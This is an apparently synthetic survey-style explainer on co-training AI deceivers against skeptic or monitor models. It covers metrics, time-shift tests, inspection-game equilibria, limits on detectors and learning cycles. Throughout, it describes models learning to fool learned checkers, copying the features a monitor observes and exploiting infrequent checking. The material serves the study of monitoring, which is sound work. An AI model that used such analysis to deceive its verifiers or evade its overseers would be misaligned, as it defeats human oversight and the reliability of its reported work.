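# Co-evolution of deceivers and skeptics in multi-agent training

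## What co-evolution of deceivers and skeptics means, and how it is measured

Deceivers and skeptics co-evolve when each keeps adapting to the other. The deceiver gains by causing false beliefs, and the skeptic gains by avoiding them. Biologists have long studied this process in mimicry, where one species copies a signal that another relies on. In artificial intelligence, it arises when developers train one model to satisfy a second model that is still learning.

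Developers training a language model to solve mathematics problems may not have time to read every solution. They could instead train a second model as a checker and reward the solver for each solution that passes. If some wrong solutions pass, the developers retrain the checker until it rejects them, then resume training the solver with the stricter checker. After ten rounds, the checker has been trained on far more kinds of error, but the solver has also had ten rounds of training in which it could learn to make errors that the current checker misses. The result could be a better checker, a more misleading solver, both, or neither.

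*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model rewarded by a learned checker may learn to fool the checker instead of solving the task. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this kind of deception for training. One model writes solution steps with errors, and a process reward model, which grades solutions step by step, has to detect them. The grader gets +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The writer loses a point for a correct step, gets nothing for an error that the grader catches, and gets its highest reward for an error that the grader misses. A separate algorithm compares each step with a reference solution to provide the *ground truth*, which is whether a case really was deceptive, determined independently of the detector.

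The writer here is a *deceiver*, a learner or organism that gains when another acts on a false belief the deceiver has caused. The grader is a *skeptic*, a party that gains by telling deceptive cases from honest ones. A *monitor* is an AI system that acts as a skeptic towards another AI model's outputs, reasoning or internal states.

Most training runs in this field use reinforcement learning. An agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more frequent. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) explains that when a second agent is also learning, the best action for the first depends on what the second does, which keeps changing as the second learns, so methods that work for a single learner lose their guarantees.

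*Co-training* means training a deceiver and a skeptic so that each keeps adapting to the other. They may learn at the same time or take turns, with one frozen while the other learns. In *self-play*, agents train against "copies or past versions of themselves" (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*). *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a process as co-evolution only if at least two parties change and each keeps shaping the other's further change. By that standard, a checker that its developers train once and then freeze does not co-evolve, even if deceivers keep trying to fool it.

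### Deception without intent

Nobody has settled whether a language model can intend anything, and researchers have mostly chosen definitions of deception that do not depend on the answer. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) takes a *functional* definition from the study of animal signals. Under this definition, deception requires a receiver that registers something from a signaler and responds in a way that benefits the signaler; withholding a signal can also count. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) adopts a similar account and compares AI researchers to people who study animal behaviour, who also cannot ask their subjects about their intentions.

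The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception more formally. A signal is deceptive if the receiver's action benefits or could benefit the signaler, the action is reasonable given what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the signaler's own. The survey also distinguishes deception from hallucination, in which a model produces unfounded content without gaining from it.

The definition can distinguish the mathematics solver's mistakes from deception. The solver's first wrong answers are mistakes, but they become deception once training has made them more common because the checker accepts them. This counts as deception even if the model has no plan to mislead, because the signal it sends misleads the checker and earns reward.

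### Three quantities to keep apart

Co-evolution can produce better detection and subtler deception at the same time. A skeptic may catch nearly everything that used to fool it while the deceiver has moved on to lies that would have defeated any earlier skeptic. To describe the outcome, a researcher needs separate figures for how often the deceiver deceives (the *deception rate*), how often the current skeptic catches the current deceiver (*same-round detection*), and how each side does against fixed past opponents.

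The deception rate and same-round detection can both fall even when the skeptic is as good as before and no individual lie has become subtler. In an invented example, a deceiver gives 200 answers, of which 60 are crude lies and 40 are subtle lies. The skeptic catches all the crude lies and 10 of the subtle ones, so same-round detection is 70%. Training then makes the deceiver answer honestly wherever it used to lie crudely, and changes nothing else. The deception rate falls from 50% to 20%, and same-round detection falls to 25% because the skeptic still catches 10 of the 40 subtle lies. The number of undetected lies is 30 both before and after training.

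Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026), in *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, guard against similarly misleading scores in a population of negotiating language-model agents. They argue that if all the agents improve at once, scores within the population may not change, because each agent also faces better rivals. So they also test every agent against a panel of opponents that stays fixed from the start. The population's average score against this panel can rise merely because selection discards the weaker agents, so they count a run as training only when its final average beats the score of the best member of the starting population.

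Same-round scores are an unreliable measure of progress. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) note that a flat score is equally consistent with both sides stagnating and both steadily improving, while a rising score may mean only that the opponent has got worse. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call such curves "effectively meaningless" as a record of progress.

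In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), an attacker and a team of defenders learn against each other. The defenders' survival time rises and falls, which the paper treats as the hallmark of an arms race. But the paper also describes the attacker moving from one formation to another and the defenders following, in "a continuous cycle of strategies and counter-strategies", and cycling alone would produce the same rise and fall. The paper's better evidence is that when one side stopped adapting, the other's development soon stalled. This is good reason to think each side drives the other, but it doesn't show whether either ends up stronger than it began.

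### The time-shift test

A *time-shift test* addresses this problem by pitting one side against opponents from earlier and later stages. Koskella and Parr (2015) describe the logic for hosts and parasites in *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*. If both keep adapting, pairings from the same moment may show hardly any change, since each new defence meets a new attack. Holding one side constant in time and varying the other reveals the change.

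C(s, d) is the share of lies by the deceiver from round d that the skeptic from round s catches. Same-round detection is C(1, 1), C(2, 2), C(3, 3) and so on, and the time-shift test measures the pairs from different rounds. The table gives invented figures for two training runs in which same-round detection stays at 70%.

| Share of lies caught (invented figures) | Run with escalation | Run with cycling |
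|---|---|---|
| Skeptic 1 against deceiver 1 | 70% | 70% |
| Skeptic 3 against deceiver 3 | 70% | 70% |
| Skeptic 3 against deceiver 1 | 95% | 45% |
| Skeptic 1 against deceiver 3 | 40% | 85% |

Under *escalation*, both sides improve against all earlier opponents, whatever happens to the score between current ones. Skeptic 1 catches 70% of deceiver 1's lies and the new skeptic catches 95% of the same lies, so detection has improved. Skeptic 1 catches only 40% of the new deceiver's lies, so deception has become subtler. Under *cycling*, each side beats its latest opponent but loses its ability to beat older ones. Skeptic 3 has lost much of skeptic 1's ability and catches only 45% of deceiver 1's lies, while deceiver 3 would do worse against skeptic 1 than deceiver 1 did. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes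 that this kind of forgetting is a well-known weakness of self-play.

A sound comparison uses cells in which two skeptics face the same deceiver. If skeptic 3 catches 95% of deceiver 1's lies and 70% of deceiver 3's, that could simply mean that deceiver 1 was a poor liar and easy to catch. Koskella and Parr faced a version of this problem, since bacteria might have looked resistant to viruses from earlier in the season only because those samples held fewer viruses. They ran a second experiment that tested early and late bacteria against the same early viruses.

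Two rounds are also too few, because a skeptic in a cycling run may still do well against a recent deceiver and fail only against older ones. For this reason, *Phage-driven coevolution reveals trade-off between antibiotic and phage resistance in Salmonella anatum* treats a steady rise in resistance or infectivity from past to present to future as the signature of an arms race, and peaks or troughs along the way as a sign of fluctuation.

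Testing agents against opponents from other generations can reveal progress that doesn't show up in their scores against current opponents. Simione and Nolfi evolved simulated predator and prey robots whose scores against each other stayed roughly level over long stretches. Predators of generation 150,000 scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation but about 0.6 against prey of generation 10,000. Later robots also generally did better than their ancestors against opponents from still later generations, which neither had met.

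Cartlidge and Bullock reviewed 22 published plots of current champions against ancestral opponents. Eight showed smooth progress, four showed none, and ten showed an irregular patchwork that some researchers had interpreted as cycling. Using populations that played rock-paper-scissors, they found that irregular cycles and random drift both produce this patchwork, so researchers cannot tell from such a plot which one occurred.

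Even a clean result would apply to only one training run. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, distinguish local progress, against current opponents, from historical progress, against past ones, and global progress, against all possible ones. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, point out that a lineage can beat all its own ancestors and still be mediocre by any wider standard, so they match individuals from separate runs. Testing an agent against opponents from a different training run is called *cross-play*. It is probably the more informative test for a monitor, because the model it will have to watch may lie in ways that its training partner never discovered.

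### Other outcomes

Co-evolution can also have outcomes other than escalation and cycling. Nolfi and Pagliuca cite a list by the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs: one side can drive the other extinct, one side can reach its optimum and keep the other from reaching its own, both can settle at a local optimum, or the race can cycle endlessly.

The closest equivalent of extinction in machine training is *disengagement*, in which one side wins so completely that the other gets no signal to learn from. If the skeptic catches every lie, good and bad lies earn the same reward, so the deceiver can't learn which work better. If the skeptic catches none, it has the same problem. Same-round detection then stays near 100% or near zero, and both sides stop improving or change without direction.

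A deceiver may also *turn honest* because lying no longer increases its reward. Developers want this outcome, but counting the skeptic's flags can't distinguish it from a deceiver that has learned to evade every check, since the count falls to zero in both cases. Telling them apart requires ground truth about when the deceiver lied.

Joint training can also fail in ways that make the skeptic look good. *$V_1$* (2026), which trains a model to solve problems and to verify solutions, describes a loop in which the solver drifts into empty or trivially wrong answers. The verifier easily rejects these and earns a high reward, so it appears to detect errors very well even though the solver has become useless.

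### Error rates and the decision threshold

Many detectors give each case a suspicion score, and the people who run them choose the threshold above which a case is flagged, so what a detector catches depends partly on that choice. The *true positive rate* is the share of deceptive cases that the detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of honest cases that it flags.

Suppose a skeptic reads 1,000 answers, 100 of them deceptive. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags 90 of the deceptive answers and 180 of the 900 honest ones, for a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 20%. With the threshold at 0.8, the same model flags 70 deceptive answers and 18 honest ones, for rates of 70% and 2%. A rise in detection from 70% to 90% between two rounds of co-training may therefore come only from a lower threshold, and a skeptic that flags everything detects 100% of deceptive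 answers. A fair time-shift test sets each skeptic's threshold so that all of them flag the same share of the same honest answers, say 2%, then compares how many deceptive answers they catch.

No choice of threshold helps when a skeptic's scores carry no information. *$V_1$* describes another failure, in which the verifier learns to give every solution a middling score such as 0.5, which is never very wrong. Any threshold below that score flags every solution and any above it flags none, so the two rates are always equal.

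The share of flags that are correct also depends on how often the deceiver lies. At the stricter threshold, 70 of the 88 flags are correct, about four in five. If the deceiver now lies in only 10 of the 1,000 answers and both error rates stay the same, the skeptic catches 7 lies and raises about 20 false alarms, so roughly one flag in four is correct. Users will trust the skeptic less, even though only the deceiver's behavior has changed.

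### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can use a mathematical model to prove that certain incentives lead to cycling or to honesty whenever the model's assumptions hold. They need experiments to find out whether neural networks with finite training meet those assumptions.

Mimicry in birds and insects is real deception that affects survival and has evolved over many generations. But field biologists usually see it at only one point in time and have to infer its history by comparing different places. Koskella and Parr explain the limit of such comparisons using parasites that do better on local hosts than on distant ones. The parasites may have adapted to hosts that differ for reasons unrelated to the parasites, so the pattern is not direct evidence that the two have shaped each other.

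Time-shift tests are possible when past populations can be revived. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* (Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella, 2015) mentions banks of seeds, eggs and spores, as well as frozen samples. For simulated robots, a saved file is enough. A virus that enters a bacterium creates no false belief, so experiments of this kind are relevant to deception only as examples of how contests between adapting opponents unfold.

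In games between AI agents, the agents can lie in words, and the game record can supply the ground truth for checking their statements. The rules determine when lying is advantageous, so a deception rate measured in one game may not apply to another game or to work outside games.

Training runs with verifiers, defenders or lie detectors come closest to having a monitor that learns alongside the model it watches. Developers can save copies of both sides at every stage, which makes time-shift tests easy to run. Zong and colleagues recommend testing against historical partners and using evaluators that stay outside the training loop. One such evaluator is a *held-out monitor*, whose verdicts never influence training. Researchers use it to check the monitor that is part of training.

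The main weakness of such runs is that researchers have usually designed the deceiver to deceive. In the process-reward experiment, the writer loses a point for each correct step, so the experiment could never show the writer becoming honest, however good the grader became. The researchers can compute a true positive rate only because they have a reference solution for every problem, and no such reference exists for a model that has come to deceive without anyone asking it to.

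## What game theory and learning dynamics predict

Some theorists study contests like this one by looking for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies at which neither side could do better by changing its own strategy alone. Others follow two learners step by step to see whether they reach one. Learners can circle an equilibrium forever without settling there, so a forecast for co-training needs both kinds of result.

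### The inspection game

The *inspection game* models a skeptic's trade-off between wasting effort on checking honest statements and encouraging lies by not checking. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists applications to arms control, tax auditing, fare evasion and pollution. The deceiver chooses whether to lie and the skeptic chooses whether to check, and neither sees the other's choice first. The deceiver gains g from an unchecked lie and loses L from a checked one. The skeptic loses c by checking and d from an unchecked lie, where d is larger than c. We assume for now that a check always exposes a lie.

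| | Skeptic checks | Skeptic does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver lies | deceiver −L, skeptic −c | deceiver +g, skeptic −d |
| Deceiver is honest | deceiver 0, skeptic −c | deceiver 0, skeptic 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the deceiver always lies, the skeptic should always check. The deceiver should then be honest, so the skeptic should stop checking, and the deceiver should go back to lying. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

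A lie gains the deceiver g if the skeptic doesn't check it and loses L if the skeptic does, while honesty yields zero. If the skeptic checks a share q of cases, lying yields (1 − q)g − qL on average, so the deceiver is indifferent between lying and honesty when q = g/(g + L). A check reduces the skeptic's payoff by c, and an unchecked lie reduces it by d. If the deceiver lies in a share p of cases, skipping a check loses the skeptic pd on average, so the skeptic is indifferent between checking and not checking when p = c/d. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) derives the same equilibrium for criminals and police, with a reward for each detected crime in place of averted damage.

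Let g = 1, L = 4, c = 1 and d = 20. The skeptic then checks 20% of cases, and the deceiver lies in 5%. In 1,000 cases, the deceiver tells 50 lies, of which the skeptic catches 10 and misses 40.

At equilibrium, each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs. If the penalty L rises from 4 to 9, the deceiver still lies in 5% of cases, but the skeptic checks 10% of cases instead of 20% and misses 45 lies per 1,000 cases instead of 40. If L stays at 4 and the cost of a check falls from 1 to 0.5, the skeptic still checks 20% of cases, but the deceiver lies in 2.5% instead of 5%.

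Tsebelis coined the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (2014, first published in 1989) for the mistake of treating an opponent's behavior as a fixed probability when the opponent responds to what you do. Someone without an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as fixed when deciding whether to go out, but a driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of meeting police that way, because police respond to how much drivers speed.

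People in laboratory experiments only partly follow the prediction. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), 196 people played 30 rounds in which half could steal from one another and half could pay to inspect. The theory predicted that raising the penalty for a detected theft from 6 points to 25 would cut inspection from 83% to 20% and leave theft at 50%. Inspection fell less than predicted, and theft also fell. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015), inspectors had stronger incentives in a later experiment with 200 people. Theft fell, as the theory predicts, but inspection rose, contrary to the theory. In both experiments, people responded to their own incentives as well as to their opponents' behavior.

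Training adjusts a neural network according to its own reward, without accounting for its opponent's incentives. A harsher penalty may therefore reduce lying at first, but the reduction will last only if the skeptic keeps checking after lies become rare.

*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) objects that the two sides' payoffs are not independent, particularly in tax evasion. If a tax office keeps the fines it collects, for example, a larger fine makes each audit more worthwhile, so evasion falls after all. In co-training, developers write both reward functions, so they can create such a link by rewarding the skeptic more for catching the lies that carry the largest penalties.

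### Committing to a checking rate

The skeptic does much better if it can announce its checking rate and stick to it. In the example, the skeptic loses an average of 1 per case at equilibrium, whether it checks (a loss of 1) or not (a 5% chance of losing 20). If it instead commits to checking slightly more than 20% of cases, lying has a negative expected payoff for the deceiver. The deceiver then stops lying, and the skeptic loses only about 0.2 per case, from checking.

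Von Stengel proves a version of this for an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover. If the inspector commits to the random schedule he would have used anyway, the other party obeys the rules until the inspections run out, then breaks the rules whenever it can. The commitment has to be credible, so von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel with verifiable probabilities that decides whether to inspect in each period.

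The inspector's schedule also doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, so he can follow it without knowing what he has missed. A monitor likewise has no record of the lies it missed. Developers could commit it to a similar schedule by fixing the share of outputs that receive a resource-intensive check. A monitor that learns to check less whenever lies are rare will allow them to become common again.

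### Checks that miss

Real checks miss some lies. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) adds a probability λ that an inspection catches a violator. The expected payoff from a lie is then g − qλ(g + L), and a check prevents an expected λd of damage per lie. The checking rate becomes g/(λ(g + L)), and the lying rate becomes c/(λd). The table applies these formulas to the running example.

| Case (invented figures) | Share of cases checked | Share of cases with a lie | Lies missed per 1,000 cases |
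|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1, L = 4, c = 1, d = 20, every check works | 20% | 5% | 40 |
| Penalty L rises to 9 | 10% | 5% | 45 |
| Cost of a check c falls to 0.5 | 20% | 2.5% | 20 |
| A check exposes half of lies (λ = 0.5) | 40% | 10% | 80 |

If a check exposes fewer than one lie in five, the deceiver gains by lying even when the skeptic checks everything, because the expected gain, 1 − 5λ, is then positive. A larger penalty could still deter lying.

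The model leaves out false alarms. If the skeptic loses nothing by rejecting honest cases, its best strategy is to reject everything. This matters when training models to resist attack, because they can learn to refuse every request.

### The limit on any detector

The share of lies that a check exposes depends on how far lies differ from honest statements in whatever the skeptic can observe. Statisticians measure that difference with the *total variation distance*, or TV. If P(x) is the probability of observing x in an honest case and Q(x) is its probability in a deceptive case, then

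TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum runs over everything the skeptic might observe. TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap.

With equal numbers of honest and deceptive cases, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. For each observation x, an ideal detector picks the more probable source, so x adds half the larger of P(x) and Q(x) to its accuracy. The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half their absolute difference, so adding these contributions over all x gives (1 + TV)/2.

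Suppose a skeptic can see only whether an answer cites a source, and that 80% of honest answers and 60% of deceptive ones cite one. The total variation distance (TV) is then ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, so the best possible accuracy is 60% when honest and deceptive answers are equally common. The skeptic reaches it by flagging every answer without a source, which catches 40% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 20% of honest ones.

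*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) applies the same result to detecting AI-written text, expressing it as a minimum error of (1 − TV)/2. Better algorithms and more training data can bring a detector closer to this limit but not past it. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives a form that suits monitors, in which the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. If a developer tolerates false alarms on 2% of honest answers and TV is 0.2, no detector can catch more than 22% of lies.

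More evidence can raise the limit. Chakraborty and colleagues show that when a detector sees many independent samples from one source, the total variation distance between the distributions of the two possible collections approaches 1 exponentially fast. In the citation example, suppose a skeptic sees 25 answers from a model that is either always honest or always deceptive. An honest model leaves out the source in about 5 of them and a deceptive one in about 10. A skeptic that flags any model with 8 or more omissions is right about 87% of the time, compared with 60% when it sees only one answer.

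Pooling is much less effective against a model that lies only occasionally. If the model lies in 5% of its answers, the distance between its answers and an honest model's shrinks from 0.2 to 0.01. The number of answers the skeptic needs grows with the inverse square of that distance, so it needs about 400 times as many, or roughly 10,000. Even then, it can tell only that the model sometimes lies, not which answers are lies.

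The limit also depends on which two distributions are compared, as Schnell shows by contrasting two studies of essay detectors. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written without AI. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of them. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so the essays looked more human once AI had actually been used. The detectors had relied on how predictable the wording was, which is easy to change. Yang Jiang and colleagues built detectors for essays from one standardized examination and reported near-perfect separation of human and AI writing. Monitors need cross-play tests because their accuracy likewise depends on which deceivers they face.

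### Forgers that copy the honest distribution

A deceiver in co-training can reduce TV by making its lies look more like honest cases. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) analyzes where this leads if nothing stops it. A *generative adversarial network* consists of a generator, which turns random noise into samples such as images, and a discriminator, which learns to estimate the probability that a sample is real rather than generated. The generator learns to make the discriminator fail. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police.

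Against a fixed generator, the ideal discriminator assigns each sample x the probability P(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)) of being real, where P is now the distribution of real samples and Q that of generated ones. In the citation example, the ideal skeptic estimates a 33% chance that an answer without a source is honest (0.2/(0.2 + 0.4)) and a 57% chance that an answer with a source is. The deceiver therefore benefits from citing sources more often, and once it cites them in 80% of its answers, both estimates are 50% and the skeptic can only guess.

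Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the game between the generator and the discriminator has a single optimum, where the generator reproduces the real distribution and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. They also prove that training converges there if the generator makes small enough updates and the discriminator reaches its best response after each one.

The proof assumes models of unlimited capacity. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that, for the discriminator, this means its output at each input can take any value, independently of its outputs at other inputs. Real networks can't do this, and in their experiments Goodfellow and colleagues updated the discriminator only once for each generator update. The theorem shows which outcome the incentives favor, but a training run may stop well short of it.

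A skeptic that judges appearances alone ends up at chance, unable to tell lies from honest statements. The deceiver is still dishonest, because it has copied only the features that the skeptic observes. In image generation, a detector at chance is a success, because the developers wanted a perfect copy of the distribution of real photographs.

### Evidence that a deceiver cannot copy

The outcome changes when the skeptic can observe something that depends on whether the statement is true. Suppose the skeptic can rerun a calculation, and every honest answer passes this check while 10% of deceptive answers pass by luck. If the skeptic's observation includes the result of the check, the total variation distance (TV) between honest and deceptive answers is at least 0.9, so the skeptic can be right at least 95% of the time however well the deceiver imitates honest prose. The deceiver can lower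 TV below 0.9 only by giving more answers that pass. If the check tests exactly what the skeptic cares about, those additional passing answers must be correct.

Prover-verifier games, in which a verifier learns to judge proofs from provers that may be deceptive, depend on this kind of evidence. Honest parties can also help keep the total variation distance (TV) between honest and deceptive signals high by changing their own signals, as in the chase-away evolution that biologists look for in species with mimics.

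A skeptic can also get new evidence by asking questions. Schnell points out that a detector reading a finished essay can use only what the essay contains, while an examiner can choose each question based on the previous answer. The limit still applies to the resulting conversation, but the examiner can pick the questions on which honest and dishonest respondents differ most. Choosing questions this way never lowers the best possible accuracy, because the examiner could always use a fixed list instead. Schnell also discusses cryptographically signed records of how a text was produced, which give a verifier evidence beyond the wording, although a valid signature does not prove that the record is true or complete.

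Using such evidence usually takes more work than reading an answer, so it raises c as well as λ in the inspection game. A check that exposes all lies instead of half of them lowers the equilibrium lying rate only if c less than doubles.

### Learners that circle the equilibrium

Even when a game has a good equilibrium, two learners may not reach it. In a minimal example, the deceiver chooses a number x, which is positive if it leans towards inventing sources and negative if it leans towards inventing figures. The skeptic chooses a number y, which is positive if it concentrates on sources and negative if it concentrates on figures. The skeptic gains xy and the deceiver loses the same amount, so the skeptic does well when it looks in the right place and both numbers have the same sign. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither side leans either way.

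Suppose both sides improve by gradient steps of size s, moving at the same time in the direction that helps them most. The new values are x − sy and y + sx. Squaring and adding them gives

(x − sy)² + (y + sx)² = (1 + s²)(x² + y²),

so every step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + s²). With s = 0.1, that factor is about 1.005. After 100 steps the pair has gone around the equilibrium about 1.6 times and is 1.64 times as far away as at the start. After 1,000 steps it is about 145 times as far away. Each learner has followed its own gradient correctly throughout.

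Smaller steps slow the outward drift. With steps half as large and twice as many, the distance grows by a factor of only 1.28. If the learners take turns, so that the skeptic responds to the deceiver's new x, the distance stays within fixed bounds, but the two still cycle. Alternating training, which many developers use, can therefore prevent this kind of runaway growth without preventing cycling.

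Averaging the positions over past play gives a point closer to the equilibrium than the latest position. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with step size s = 0.1, the average of the first 100 positions is about 0.26 from the equilibrium, while the latest position is 1.64 away. The average is closer because periods when the skeptic overchecks sources largely cancel those when it overchecks figures. With a fixed step size, this benefit eventually disappears because the spiral keeps growing and the later loops dominate the average.

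Averaging also doesn't improve the latest skeptic, which still looks in the wrong place much of the time. To benefit, developers would have to deploy the average strategy, for example by choosing a saved version of the skeptic at random for each case. Averaging two networks' weights doesn't necessarily average their behavior.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) shows that cycling also occurs beyond this example. Its results cover a large family of algorithms in which each player adds up what every option would have earned so far and favors the best ones, with a penalty for putting too much weight on any one option. The analysis is for *zero-sum games*, where one side's gain is the other's loss, in the limit of very small steps. If both sides must mix all their options at equilibrium, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to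 its starting point infinitely often, even if the two sides use different penalties.

The proof has two parts. First, the motion preserves volume in the space of accumulated payoffs, so a set of starting points can never shrink to a single point. Second, a quantity stays constant along each path, which keeps the path bounded. The learners converge only if the game has a unique equilibrium at which neither side randomizes, and the inspection game has no such equilibrium.

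The same algorithms do very well on *regret*, a common measure of learning. A player's regret is the gap between its average payoff and what the best single strategy would have earned against the same opponents. In the setting that Mertikopoulos and colleagues study, regret shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time spent learning. A skeptic can therefore have almost no regret while its current strategy keeps cycling, so a good average score over a training run is weak evidence that the final skeptic performs well.

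Ishikawa and Fontanari also find closed cycles in the inspection game, which is not zero-sum. When members of large populations of criminals and police copy whoever does better, crime rises until inspection is worthwhile, inspection rises until crime no longer is, and both fall again. Averaged over a full cycle, the crime and inspection rates exactly equal their equilibrium values.

The peaks can be far worse than the average. In one example with ten citizens for each inspector, the average crime rate was 25%, but with a very large penalty almost everyone committed crimes at the peak. The harsh penalty had made inspection so rare that crime could spread widely before the inspectors responded. A developer who deploys the latest monitor might be deploying one from such a point in the cycle.

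### Populations and memory of past opponents

Whether self-play yields steady progress depends on the structure of the game. In a *transitive* game, if agent A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C, so beating the latest opponent is progress. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) note in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play produces ever stronger agents when a game is approximately transitive. In a non-transitive game such as rock-paper-scissors, self-play can cycle through the same strategies, and "stronger" has a clear meaning only relative to specified opponents.

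Deception can have both transitive and cyclic structure. Learning to check arithmetic more carefully may help a skeptic against every kind of numerical lie. But if the skeptic can maintain only two of three skills at once (checking sources, checking figures and spotting omissions), the deceiver can always switch to lies that only the missing skill would catch. A skeptic that trains only against the latest deceiver is then likely to cycle through the skills.

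For such games, Balduzzi and colleagues train a varied population of agents instead of a single lineage. In two highly non-transitive resource allocation games, their method consistently produced stronger populations than existing methods did. The researchers knew the payoffs in those games, though, and a population of large language models would take far more compute to train.

A remedy that takes less computation is to save past opponents and train against a random selection of them. Researchers in evolutionary computation, which improves programs by selection and mutation, call this collection a *hall of fame*. The learner then faces something like its opponent's average behavior, so it is less likely to lose old skills while learning to beat the latest version. Because the saved deceivers use only the lies they found earlier, training against them helps a skeptic retain its skills but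 doesn't protect it against new kinds of deception.

Co-evolution works well on some problems even without much memory. *Creativity in Evolution* describes a 1990 experiment in which Daniel Hillis evolved programs for sorting lists of numbers together with the lists that tested them. The programs earned reward for sorting correctly, and the lists earned it for making the programs fail. The resulting programs were consistently better and faster than those evolved on a fixed set of tests. It is easy to check whether a list is in order, so a program could not earn reward by only appearing to sort. Skills probably also carried over better than in rock-paper-scissors, since a program that handles difficult lists often handles easy ones too.

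### Disengagement and its remedies

Keeping a hall of fame of past opponents does little to prevent disengagement. In *Caring versus Sharing*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2003) note that few of the usual techniques for sustaining progress in co-evolution address the problem. When populations disengage, selection stops but mutation continues. Most random changes to a nearly optimal program make it worse, so a population that has come close to the best possible solution is likely to degenerate.

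*Dynamically Adapting Parasite Virulence to Combat Coevolutionary Disengagement* describes a remedy called *reduced virulence*, which holds back the population that has an advantage built into the game. The idea comes from parasites, which can lose by harming their hosts too much. An attacker that defeats every opponent no longer earns the top score. That score might go instead to one that wins three contests in four, so that the losing side still has some successes for selection to act on.

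In *Caring versus Sharing*, reduced virulence lessened the effects of disengagement in a simple test problem, counting ones. Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, also tried it on sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put numbers in order. Their results suggest that it can help in practical problems. Both studies evolved small programs. The same reward would give a monitor an incentive to let some lies through, so developers would want to apply the technique to the deceiver used in training instead, or remove it from the monitor before deployment.

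Early in the training of a generative adversarial network, the generator's forgeries are crude. The discriminator rejects them with near certainty, which leaves the generator with almost no learning signal. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to maximize log D instead of minimizing log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that a forgery is real. The equilibrium stays the same, but when D is 0.01 the new signal is about 99 times as strong. This method requires a graded score, so it can't help a deceiver whose skeptic returns only "accept" or "reject".

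Training can also go wrong when the skeptic falls behind the deceiver. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that a generator that trains too long without an update to the discriminator may collapse to a narrow range of outputs. A deceiver can similarly win by repeating one lie that works, and the skeptic then sees too little variety to learn much.

Chance can end the cycles of crime and inspection. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who changed strategy only by copying someone more successful. In such finite populations, everyone on one side eventually happens to make the same choice, which leaves no one to copy the other choice from. Crime survived most often at intermediate penalties. Very large penalties almost eliminated it, because crime fell so low during the cycle that a small fluctuation wiped it out. Penalties barely above the gain from crime had the same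 effect, because they kept nearly all inspectors inspecting.

When inspectors were extremely scarce, the result depended on how common crime was at the start. If crime was too rare to make inspection worthwhile, the inspectors quickly stopped inspecting, and crime then took over completely. A monitor that starts training when deception is rare could likewise learn that checking is not worthwhile. The simulated inspectors could never resume inspecting once all of them had stopped, but most reinforcement learners occasionally try unlikely actions, which could help a monitor rediscover checking. Developers could also prevent the problem by including deceptive examples from the start.

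### Variables that decide the outcome

A deceiver's ability to copy honest signals matters most because it limits the effect of every other factor. As its lies come to resemble honest cases, λ falls. With the payoffs used above, no amount of checking deters lying once λ drops below 0.2. Above that level, the lying rate depends on the cost of checking relative to the damage a check averts. If λ falls from 1 to 0.5, the cost of checking must halve to keep the lying rate at 5%.

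The deceiver and the skeptic remain useful training partners only if neither learns much faster than the other. If the skeptic learns much faster, the deceiver gets no learning signal, and if the skeptic learns much more slowly, the deceiver learns to exploit a single weakness.

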